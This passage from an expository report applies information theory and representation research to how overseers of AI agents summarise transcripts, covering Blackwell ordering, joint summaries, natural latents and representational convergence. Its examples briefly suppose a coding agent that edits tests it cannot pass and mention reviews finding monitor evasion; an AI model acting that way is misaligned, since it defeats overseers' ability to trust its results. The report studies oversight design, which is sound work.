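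Which report is better can also depend on how many actions the overseer can choose from. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) gives an example with three possible states. Suppose the states stand for three sub-agents, one of which caused a failure, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. One report identifies the culprit half the time and otherwise gives no information. Another always rules out one of the two innocent sub-agents, chosen at random. For any decision with only two options, the first report is at least as good. But an overseer who must choose one of the three sub-agents to keep running can always avoid the culprit with the second report, and will choose it one time in six with the first.

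### No single best combination

For any two partitions, there is one coarsest partition that refines both and one finest partition that both refine. An ordering in which every pair has such a least upper bound and greatest lower bound is called a lattice. Noisy summaries are compared using Blackwell's order, which Bertschinger and Rauh proved is a lattice when there are only two possible states, but not when there are more.

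Their proof represents each summary as a geometric body that captures which two-option decisions the summary supports. If two summaries had a greatest lower bound, its body would have to be the overlap of their bodies. With two states, the bodies are polygons, and the overlap is always the body of some summary. With three states, the overlap can have triangular faces, which a summary's body never has.

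Two overseers with noisy summaries can still combine them by reporting both, and the combined summary serves each overseer at least as well as its own did. But there may be no least informative summary that does this. For any summary that serves both overseers, there can be another that also does but lacks some information the first contains. Two designers who each try to build the smallest joint summary could therefore end up with different ones without either making a mistake.

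The effect of coarse-graining, which means merging cases so that they count as the same, depends on whether it happens before or after the summary is made. Merging two entries in a finished summary adds noise, so it never helps a reader. But Rauh and colleagues found that merging cases before the judge sees them can help with some decisions, even though it never increases the number of bits of information the summary carries.

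In their example, 3/8 of episodes are harmless, 3/8 call for undoing the agent's changes, and 1/4 call for shutting the agent down. The reader earns a point for each correct undo or shutdown, and nothing for harmless episodes, whatever the reader does. The judge marks harmless episodes green and shutdown episodes red. It marks undo episodes red two times in three, so the reader often can't tell them from shutdown episodes. The reader can average at most 3/8 of a point per episode. Now suppose the judge can't distinguish harmless episodes from undo episodes, and marks both green two times in three, which is their average rate in the original scheme. More undo episodes then get a green mark, and the reader's best score rises to 1/2.

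The original judge was most accurate about harmless episodes, where accuracy didn't help the reader. The improvement depends on the judge marking in a fixed way. A judge that could adapt its marks to the reader's goal would never do worse with more detail, because it could ignore any detail it didn't need.

### The price of a joint summary

A joint summary that lets both overseers recover their facts without error needs as many bits as there is uncertainty about S and Q together:

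H(S,Q) = H(S) + H(Q|S)

If S and Q are independent, a combined report takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as two separate reports. If they agree 90% of the time, it takes 1 + h(0.1) = 1.469 bits, averaged over many episodes, which saves the 0.531 bits that the separate reports share.

A combined summary needs fewer bits if the overseers accept some errors. Karakasis and Saad describe a joint version of the rate-distortion function that gives each reader a separate tolerance. If each overseer tolerates a 10% error rate and S and Q agree 90% of the time, one bit is enough, because reporting S exactly lets the product overseer guess Q with 90% accuracy. A one-bit report can also divide the errors evenly. If the writer records the common value when S and Q agree and tosses a coin when they don't, each overseer is wrong 5% of the time. Somebody has to decide which overseer bears the errors, because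 the mathematics doesn't determine it. When S and Q are independent, one bit isn't enough, because each fact needs 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits and the two together need 1.062.

A joint summary can also consist of a shared page that both overseers read and a private page for each, an arrangement information theorists call a Gray-Wyner network. The best length for the shared page depends on whether the aim is to reduce writing or reading. Suppose each overseer wants to learn a one-bit fact, and the two facts agree 90% of the time. By Karakasis and Saad's formulas, keeping the total written to 1.469 bits requires a shared page of at least 0.873 bits. With 0.298 bits on each private page, each overseer then reads 1.171 bits to learn one bit. If each is to read only one bit, the shared page must be empty, and the total rises to 2 bits.

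In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026), de Andrade, Harell and Bajić trained neural networks to compress images in this way for two vision tasks at once. Across three experiments, their networks sent on average about 82% fewer bits than separate single-task compressors with comparable task performance. They also concluded that the common part often can't be isolated completely, so a designer has to put some private material on the shared page or repeat some shared material on the private pages.

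### When one representation serves every goal

In these examples the overseers chose their report to suit two known questions. A universal representation is a single encoding from which different readers, each with its own method of decoding, can meet every goal in some set Θ. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression*, developed the idea for images that should be both accurate and realistic. The cost of universality is the rate penalty,

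R(Θ) − the largest R(g) for any single goal g in Θ,

where R(Θ) is the lowest rate at which one representation can serve all the goals, and R(g) is the lowest rate for goal g alone. The penalty is zero if a representation just long enough for the most demanding goal can serve all the others too.

When two goals each require one fact without error, the entropies determine the penalty. De Andrade and colleagues colored images of handwritten digits in three ways, then asked for both the digit and the color. The table applies the definition to their numbers and to the two-bit example.

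| Facts wanted | Bits for both | Bits for the more demanding fact | Rate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and Q, independent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S and Q, agreeing 90% of the time | 1.469 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Digit and color, one color per digit | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Digit and color, a few colors per digit | 5.12 | 3.32 | 1.80 |
| Digit and color, independent | 6.64 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

*A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose, 2025) finds a zero penalty in a less trivial case. The source is a single number with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. One goal is to reconstruct the number with a small squared error, and the other is to reduce uncertainty about a second normal variable correlated with it. The penalty is zero for any set of such goals. This makes sense because both goals depend on the same number and differ only in how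 precisely it must be known.

Nguyen and colleagues have no such guarantee for other sources, but they show that, at a fixed rate, requiring the best possible classification at most doubles the squared error of the reconstruction. They also tested whether an encoder trained for one goal could serve others, by freezing it and training new decoders. They used handwritten digits, at up to 4.75 bits per image, and photographs of house numbers, at up to 30 bits. An encoder trained for good classification also supported reconstructions about as accurate as those from systems trained for reconstruction. An encoder trained for reconstruction did not support good classification, because no new decoder could restore information needed to identify the digit if the encoder hadn't preserved it.

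The simplest discrete source is harder to analyze than the Gaussian one. In *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2026) studied a source that produces a single yes-or-no value, with a second yes-or-no fact to classify. They derived numerically computable upper and lower bounds on the penalty, but no exact formula.

A safety reviewer and a product manager want different facts about an episode, so they are closer to the table's positive cases than to the Gaussian one. A more precise answer to one question helps with the other only to the extent that the two facts are correlated. Two safety reviewers who want the same measurement at different levels of precision are closer to the Gaussian case, and one report may serve both with little or no extra length.

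## Whether the structure of the world forces overseers to agree

In the Gaussian case, one report could serve every goal at no extra length because all the goals depended on the same number. This is a property of the source. If most of what anyone might ask about a system depends on the same few quantities, overseers with very different goals will have reason to keep those quantities, and their summaries will have much in common. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the world is largely like this.

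### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The proposal is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay that argues against it, describes it as the claim that some fairly short summaries capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on using them.

The standard example is a box of gas. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, points out that every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts out even slightly uncertain soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. After that, the observer's best predictions depend only on the quantities that collisions can't change, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This holds whether the observer is a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

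If a target model resembles the gas, a few stable traits will carry nearly all the information that one stretch of its behavior gives about another, and competent overseers will tend to find those traits. (The next section looks at whether separately trained networks in fact develop similar representations.)

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn the idea into a theorem about two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two distant regions of the gas or two coding sessions by the same agent. A latent is a variable that an observer uses to explain the observables but doesn't measure directly.

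A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once M is known:

I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0

Somebody who knows M learns nothing more about one observable by examining the other. A latent R is redundant if each observable determines it alone, so that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bicycle, which one can read off any small patch of a picture of it.

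A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent, to a good approximation. It is redundant because any region of moderate size gives nearly the same estimate of it. It also mediates because, given the temperature, the detailed states of regions far enough apart are independent.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then M determines R. Intuitively, M contains all the information the two observables share, and R is part of that information.

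The proof for two observables takes one line of information theory, which is also the language of an alternative proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*:

H(R|M) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0

The first step holds because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal R, and the information a variable carries about itself is its entropy. The inequality holds because computing something from X₁ and X₂ separately can't increase the information they share. The last step follows from the definition of mediation. Somebody who knows M therefore has no uncertainty about R.

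A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same summary with different labels.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observables X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

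The "if" half is the theorem above, with Bob's latent as M and Alice's as R. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well, which makes it redundant. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* adds that one has to assume from the start that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which explains nothing but satisfies the condition because anyone can compute it.

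Under these assumptions, if Alice's latent is natural, Bob can always work it out from his own, though his may also contain a great deal that hers doesn't.

The result also tolerates small failures. If mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, then

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂),

so the uncertainty left over is no larger than the sum of the three errors.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is effectively the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The first batch's median can be computed exactly from that batch and nearly always predicted from the second, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining.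 Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt for about 6% of possible biases, and in that range its uncertainty is about one bit.

Their general bound allows for this error twice and gives 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately, as in the formula above, gives 0.058 bits. Either way, someone who knows only the bias can almost always say which side Carol wrote down.

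The grouping of the observations matters too. The error bound grows with the number of observables, so it is loose for a thousand separate rolls of a die and much tighter for two blocks of 500 rolls. An overseer who compares one month's sessions with the next month's is more likely to find an approximately natural latent than one who compares two single sessions.

### Overseers who keep less than the theorem assumes

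The guarantee holds only if each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the observables. An overseer who compresses for one goal has no reason to meet that condition.

Suppose each version of a coding agent has two possible habits, each present with probability 1/2 and independent of the other. Habit A is editing tests it can't pass, and habit B is writing more code than the user asked for. Every session reveals both habits. Every session also contains one fact of its own, N, such as whether a tool broke, which is another independent fair coin toss. Two sessions are then

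X₁ = (A, B, N₁) and X₂ = (A, B, N₂).

The natural latent is the pair (A, B). Either session reveals it, and given the pair, the sessions have nothing else in common.

| What the overseer keeps from session 1 | Length in bits | Dependence left unexplained, in bits | Natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | 1 | No |
| B only | 1 | 1 | No |
| N₁ only | 1 | 2 | No |

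If each overseer can keep only one bit, a safety overseer keeps A and a product overseer keeps B. Their summaries are incomparable and share no information, even though both overseers saw the same sessions and a natural latent exists. The theorem doesn't apply to this pair because neither A nor B mediates between the sessions. Given A, for example, the sessions still have B in common.

The theorem does imply that any overseer who explained all the dependence could work out both A and B, because each is redundant, so the natural latent is a joint summary for these two. It is also the shortest complete summary for an overseer whose goal is to predict everything predictable about the next session. In information bottleneck terms, that overseer has chosen X₂ as the relevant variable Y. The theorem therefore describes agreement among overseers who share the broad goal of prediction. It gives an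 overseer with a narrower goal no reason to keep the second bit.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. N₁ appears in only one session, so no natural latent over the sessions can contain it. Much of oversight is about facts specific to one session. Transluce's reviewers, for example, wanted to know which sessions contained severe monitor evasion. A complete account of the agent's stable habits might predict how often evasion happens, but not in which sessions.

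### Systems with no natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell also show that an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that can be computed from either variable alone. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) notes that generic probability distributions fail this condition, and connects the failure to two older measures of what variables have in common. One is an upper limit on how much a redundant latent can contain, and the other is the least a mediator can contain. An exact natural latent requires the two to be equal.

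The two measures can differ greatly. When the facts S and Q from earlier agree 90% of the time, a redundant latent carries 0 bits, but a mediator must carry at least 0.873 bits, the length of the shared page in the two-reader example.

Even 1% noise can rule out an exact natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) uses the example of Alice and Bob, who watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. The natural latent is meant to be whatever is in the room. If their one-bit readings always agree, either reading is a natural latent. If the readings agree 99% of the time, no exact natural latent exists, but either reading comes close, because it mediates exactly and the other reading leaves only h(0.01) = 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. At 90% agreement, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits out of one, which makes the guarantee too loose to be of much use. Whether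 a target model has natural latents is therefore a question of degree, and the answer has to be measured for each pair of observables.

Real systems also contain many overlapping regularities, some shared by all sessions and others by only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* (2025) aims to popularize, covers this case. It scores a way of organizing information by how many bits someone must read to recover any chosen subset of the observations, compared with the minimum possible. Two people whose schemes both reach the minimum for every subset can translate between their concepts, although one concept may correspond to another only when combined with the broader concepts above it. Here too, agreement depends on a broad purpose, because both people must want to recover any subset while reading as little as possible. An overseer who will only look up one kind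 of fact can organize its records differently.

### When predictions differ slightly

The guarantee also assumes that both agents make identical predictions about the observables. Overseers with the same goal can still predict differently, and a small difference can have large effects.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample using a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the entire message, while another is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure, but their latents differ by a million bits.

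Two safety reviewers could be in a similar position if one believed that a model's written reasoning determines its actions and the other believed that its reasoning and actions are unrelated. They would organize the same transcripts very differently because of these beliefs, whatever their goals were.

The post offers a partial repair by giving each agent a different latent, which mostly matches its original one but has a tiny chance of containing something else. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value would imply for the message. A similar bound holds generally, though it weakens as the number of observables grows. Some readers doubted that the counterexample needed repairing, because a single short experiment can overturn a theory of how the brain works, and researchers might reasonably divide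 up the brain differently before and after reading about it.

### One particle in a gas

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) is a conversation between Martín Soto and Wentworth about whether abstractions depend on the observer's goals. They began with the gas example. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that somebody who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

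Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for that person. Suppose they want to use today's measurements of the gas to predict where the particle will be some time from now. By then, chaos will have wiped out everything in those measurements except what pressure, temperature and volume convey. Wentworth allowed an exception for sufficiently fine details, such as a late digit of the particle's position. Even those quantities don't improve on a guess about such a detail, so the person needs no abstraction at all.

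Soto objected that pressure and the particle's position divide the possible states of the gas in unrelated ways. Learning the pressure leaves the position as uncertain as before, so tracking the pressure doesn't help. In this report's terms, the two summaries are incomparable. Wentworth answered that an observer can't freely choose what to track, because its instruments determine which states it can tell apart. It can only choose to discard some of the information they provide.

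Soto then restated the position, saying that what counts as a natural abstraction depends on the observer's sensors, because they determine what there is to summarize. It may also depend on goals, if the summary is meant to cover everything relevant to a particular variable instead of everything observed. Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right."

That concession covers most of what an overseer does, because a page limit forces an overseer to use the freedom to discard more. The gas argument is also about forecasting, but an overseer often wants a record of what has already happened. If an instrument can locate the particle now, somebody who cares about its position can write it down, however chaotic the gas is.

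Soto then asked why, in that case, Wentworth wasn't worried about an AI whose concepts had formed around some alien goal, such as an interest in "molecular squiggles". Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning condition emerges late, a good player spends the early turns gathering resources and information that will help with almost any condition. Such a player learns many abstractions and can pick up new ones when needed. Wentworth argued that people have this ability and that any AI that is both dangerous and highly useful will have it too. A person who isn't currently tracking molecular squiggles could understand them by paying attention to them. Soto found this plausible but thought the important question was how much convergence there would be in practice, which neither of them could quantify.

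If Wentworth is right, a safety reviewer and a product manager can each learn the other's categories, and neither is permanently unable to perceive what the other perceives. But this ability only helps somebody who can still go back to the evidence. A reviewer who recorded only habit A and deleted the transcripts can understand habit B perfectly well and still have no way to find out whether the agent had it. (A later section covers a theorem about what to keep when the goal arrives late.)

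### The strongest case against convergence

*Abstractions are not Natural* takes the objection further. It argues that when two systems share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are alike. They may have similar senses, surroundings, memory limits, or goals. A system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory could do without abstractions and store a separate instruction for every possible situation.

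To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the color of the pixel under it. Two players, both limited to short programs, are identical except in how they score. One gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The other gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4 × 4 square. The essay predicts that the first player will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle", but nobody trained the players to test this prediction.

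These two abstractions share exactly 0 bits of information, like S and Q when they are independent. Eight of the 18 pixels in each of the top and bottom halves lie in the inner square, so learning which half a pixel is in leaves the chance that it is an inner pixel at 4/9.

The essay also argues that defenders can reconcile the hypothesis with such cases only by adding conditions. If the hypothesis says only that systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals converge, it comes close to saying that identical systems are identical.

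One defender replied that the hypothesis doesn't need most of those conditions. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. A lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis only if the goals require general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. A narrower system will typically use a subset of the natural abstractions. It could in principle avoid them altogether, for instance by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more computation or data. The hypothesis still predicts that narrow systems draw their concepts from a discrete set, and that nobody will find systems using a continuous range of alternatives.

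Another reader suggested putting both players on one board. The first would then have to predict the second's moves, and so would learn "rim" and "middle". Overseers may converge in the same way, since a product manager who has to anticipate a safety reviewer's objections needs the reviewer's categories.

The pixel game shows that goals alone can determine an abstraction, but it is an extreme case because the grid starts out random. No part of the grid carries information about any other part, so its natural latent is empty and the players have no structure to converge on. A coding agent's sessions have plenty in common, and a player in a world like that would have more reason to learn concepts that don't affect its score. However, the defender concedes the point that matters most for short reports. If narrow systems use different subsets of the natural abstractions, two overseers with narrow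 goals can end up with incomparable summaries even if the hypothesis is true.

### Choosing the grain

Another objection, from physics, is that even the gas has no single correct description. Boltzmann's entropy measures how many microscopic states fit a given large-scale description. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states, and a physicist has to divide them into cells and count the cells. The laws of motion don't fix the size of the cells. Entropy calculated without cells stays constant over time, so the familiar increase appears only after a physicist chooses a coarser description. If observers can choose differently even in the textbook example, the argument goes, abstractions depend partly on the observer.

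Wentworth's account of chaos partly answers this question. In it, an observer can start with any kind of uncertainty, fine or coarse, and will soon depend on the same three quantities. Cell size also matters less than it seems, because for a fixed number of particles, larger cells of equal size lower every entropy by the same amount and don't change the differences between them.

But "after a short time" depends on a choice of timescale. Individual velocities still matter over a millionth of a second, and over a year the box may leak, so that the number of molecules is no longer fixed. Similarly, in Wentworth and Lorell's treatment of systems that change over time, the natural latent is whatever stays the same over some number of steps, T, while everything else gets scrambled, and somebody has to choose T. An overseer who wants to predict an agent's next command will care about the state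 of the current session, including any confusion the agent has fallen into, while one who wants to predict next month's sessions will care only about habits that outlast a session. If half a session is enough to reveal both the session's state and the agent's habits, the second overseer's summary can be worked out from the first's, so this difference in goals does no harm.

The choice of observables raises a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that such an assumption is circular. Dogs form an obvious cluster once you compare animals by fur, bark and genome, but knowing to look at those properties already requires some idea of what a dog is. The commenter grants that the clusters are stable once the relevant properties are given. For overseers, the equivalent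 step is deciding what to log. Two teams that record the same fields may well discover the same patterns, but each team's goal will already have influenced which fields it recorded.

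## How training tasks shape a network's internal representation

An AI overseer is a trained network, and training adjusts a network's connections until its internal activity supports good answers to particular tasks. The distinctions it can draw may therefore depend on which tasks its developers chose, a choice made before anyone decides what the overseer should log. A fair test needs networks that learn different tasks about the same world. If the worlds also differ, they could explain any difference in the distinctions the networks draw, as they could when Four Rooms, Taxi and DoorKey led to different abstractions.

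### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran such a test. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random ID number. Seven tasks pose geometric questions about the cities:

- the distance between two cities
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the angle that three cities form
- the compass direction from one city to another
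- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether two line segments cross

Park trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch on one task at a time. The training data contained only questions and answers, for example that the distance between cities 865 and 4879 is 769, and no coordinates.

The networks could not learn the crossing task when trained on it alone, but they learned the other six. Park then fitted a linear probe to each network, using a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to predict a city's coordinates. For all six tasks, the probe eventually predicted almost perfectly the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, so even a network trained only on compass directions had encoded where the cities were.

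The form of the encoding differed between tasks. In plots of the networks' activity, the distance task produced long threads of cities, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task separate clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. These patterns were fairly consistent across training runs from different random starting points. The representations differed most in directions that the probe ignored, which led Park to warn that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

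The training task affected how the networks arranged the information more than whether they had it. But these tasks make it likely that the networks will hold the same information, because every answer depends on where the cities are. This resembles the Gaussian case, in which all the goals depended on a single number. The tasks of a safety classifier and a product classifier may have much less in common.

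### Comparing two representations

Park compared networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each of two networks, CKA tabulates how similar the network's activity is for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the two tables match. Researchers can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the third unit in one has no particular relation to the third unit in the other.

Let X and Y hold the two networks' activity, with one row per input and with each column's average subtracted. The tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and

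CKA(X,Y) = ⟨K,L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K,L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K,K⟩. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a whole representation, or making all of it larger, changes nothing.

The two-bit example shows what we can and can't learn from the number. Suppose S (whether the agent was unsafe) and Q (whether it finished) are independent, and each network encodes a fact as a positive or negative value whose size is the strength of the encoding.

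| First network encodes | Second network encodes | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| S only | Q only | 0 |
| S only | S and Q equally strongly | 0.71 |
| S, and Q three times as strongly | Q, and S three times as strongly | 0.22 |

Both networks in the last row contain both facts without error, but their CKA is far lower than that of the pair in the middle row, where one network lacks Q entirely. A low CKA can therefore mean that two networks emphasize different facts, and CKA can be fairly high even when one network lacks a fact the other contains.

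### More tasks, more agreement

Among Park's single-task networks, CKA between different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and the distance task differed most from the others. Networks trained on the same task from different random starts also varied substantially, so differences in task don't explain all of the variation between networks.

Training on two tasks at once reduced both kinds of disagreement. Park compared seven of the 21 possible pairs of tasks across several random starts. Networks trained on different pairs had CKA scores above 0.84, and networks trained on the same pair from different starts scored at least 0.89. Even among networks with no task in common, average CKA rose sharply when the number of training tasks went from one to two, then leveled off near 0.85 in the later layers. Networks could also learn the crossing task once Park paired it with any other task. In a network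 trained on all seven tasks, a recognizable world map could be seen in the main directions of variation without using a probe.

The single-task networks had already reached high accuracy, so poor performance doesn't explain their differences. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. The evidence comes from small networks with one architecture in an artificial world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

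Park was testing an idea from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover the reality behind them. Natural latents were meant to support a similar claim about observers in general.

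Huh and colleagues' main argument is that each task rules out the representations that can't support it, so fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for two. Two networks that must each do many tasks are therefore likely to end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues also describe two other pressures toward similarity. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

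For evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They listed each image's nearest neighbors in each model and counted how many neighbors two models shared. Models that did well on more tasks from a standard benchmark shared more neighbors with each other. They then used pictures and their captions to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models.

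The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also limited their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system built for one purpose might rely on shortcuts that have little to do with the structure of reality.

### What networks come to share

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the hypothesis by showing that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, is above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks look alike by chance. Researchers also often compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, which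 raises the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is only about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so even a score of 0.16 reflects real agreement. They called their revision the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on one overall geometry.

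This correction hardly affects Park's result. Park described each city with 256 numbers and compared about 4,500 cities, so chance alone would give a CKA of roughly 0.05. The networks also had the same width and depth whether they trained on one task or several, and Park compared matching layers instead of searching for the best pair.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. Neighbor overlap measures only which items are related, while CKA depends on how similar they are, so the two measures differ in more than scale. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, the measure finds the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, then counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also grew with the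 models' ability and closely tracked neighbor overlap across the same 204 pairs.

A further test required the distances to match as well. Under a lenient rule, which gives a shared link 91% credit if the two networks' distances differ by 10%, the scores kept about 85% of their original value. Under a stricter rule, which gives 39% credit for the same mismatch, they kept 35% to 39%. The drop alone is weak evidence because stricter rules lower any score. The better evidence is that the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter.

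Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They start from the weighted sum of features described in the first section, where each feature stands for an attribute of the input, and split each feature's strength into two parts. One part is whether the input has the attribute, which is the same for every network. The other is the weight a network gives the attribute, which depends on its architecture, data and training objective. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, but their exact distance depends on the weights. In the last row of the CKA table, for example, both networks contain the same facts but weight them differently.

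On this account, changing the training task changes how much weight a network gives each attribute, but not which attributes it represents. However, the proof assumes that every network gives at least some minimum weight to every attribute an input has. This matters for overseers because training a network only to detect unsafe actions does not require it to give any weight to whether the agent finished, and if it gives none, it does not represent that fact.

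### When the same task forces the same solution

Two safety monitors trained separately on the same task might still represent it differently. Contravariance theory concerns the conditions under which they must represent it the same way. Cao and Yamins (2024) informally proposed that the range of possible solutions shrinks as a task gets harder, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned this idea into theorems.

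Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. On a hard enough task, weak alignment at two neighboring layers implies strong alignment, even though strong alignment is generally the stricter condition.

The reason is the nonlinear step between layers. A common choice keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so each unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a kink. If the two networks had kinks in different places, and later layers depended on those kinks, the networks would no longer match at the next layer. So if the networks are weakly aligned on both sides of the step, their kinks must coincide, and so must the units that produce them.

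Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m, the smallest number of units whose nonlinear effect any solution of the required accuracy must use there. If the layer has d units, then

share of units that match ≥ m/d.

If the layer has 100 units, a task that needs at least 80 of them guarantees that 80% match, while a task that needs only 5 guarantees that 5% match.

A second theorem removes the need to assume weak alignment at every layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and contain no redundant units, the match spreads backward through earlier layers, except in rare special cases. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They also prove versions that tolerate small errors and extend the results to transformers, where units match inside each block but not in the stream that carries information between blocks. It is still unknown whether real networks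 have little enough redundancy and whether training avoids the special cases.

The strength of this guarantee for two monitors depends on their task. A monitor that flags transcripts containing a delete command needs few units, so another monitor could do the same job with a very different representation. Judging whether an agent misled its user may require many more. But m is hard to measure, and nobody has measured it for a monitoring task.

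*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the looser relation that holds for any task. If two representations convey similar information about a detailed fact, they also do so about any coarser version of it. For example, two monitors that match on how severe an incident was will match on whether there was one. They may still discard different information that their task didn't require, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would handle a new question.

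None of these results guarantees that a safety monitor will match a product classifier, because those two networks solve different tasks.

### What narrow training leaves out

The best evidence on networks trained for different narrow tasks comes from vision. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 models using 22,248 pictures of everyday objects. They broke each model's representation into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The median universality score was 0.22, where 0 means a dimension reappeared no more than expected by chance and 1 means it appeared in every model.

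Twenty-five of the models had the same architecture and training images, but each was trained on a different task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Average scores for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. Object and scene classification produced the most widely shared dimensions, and tasks about two-dimensional image properties produced the fewest. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation among these models. Another four models differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

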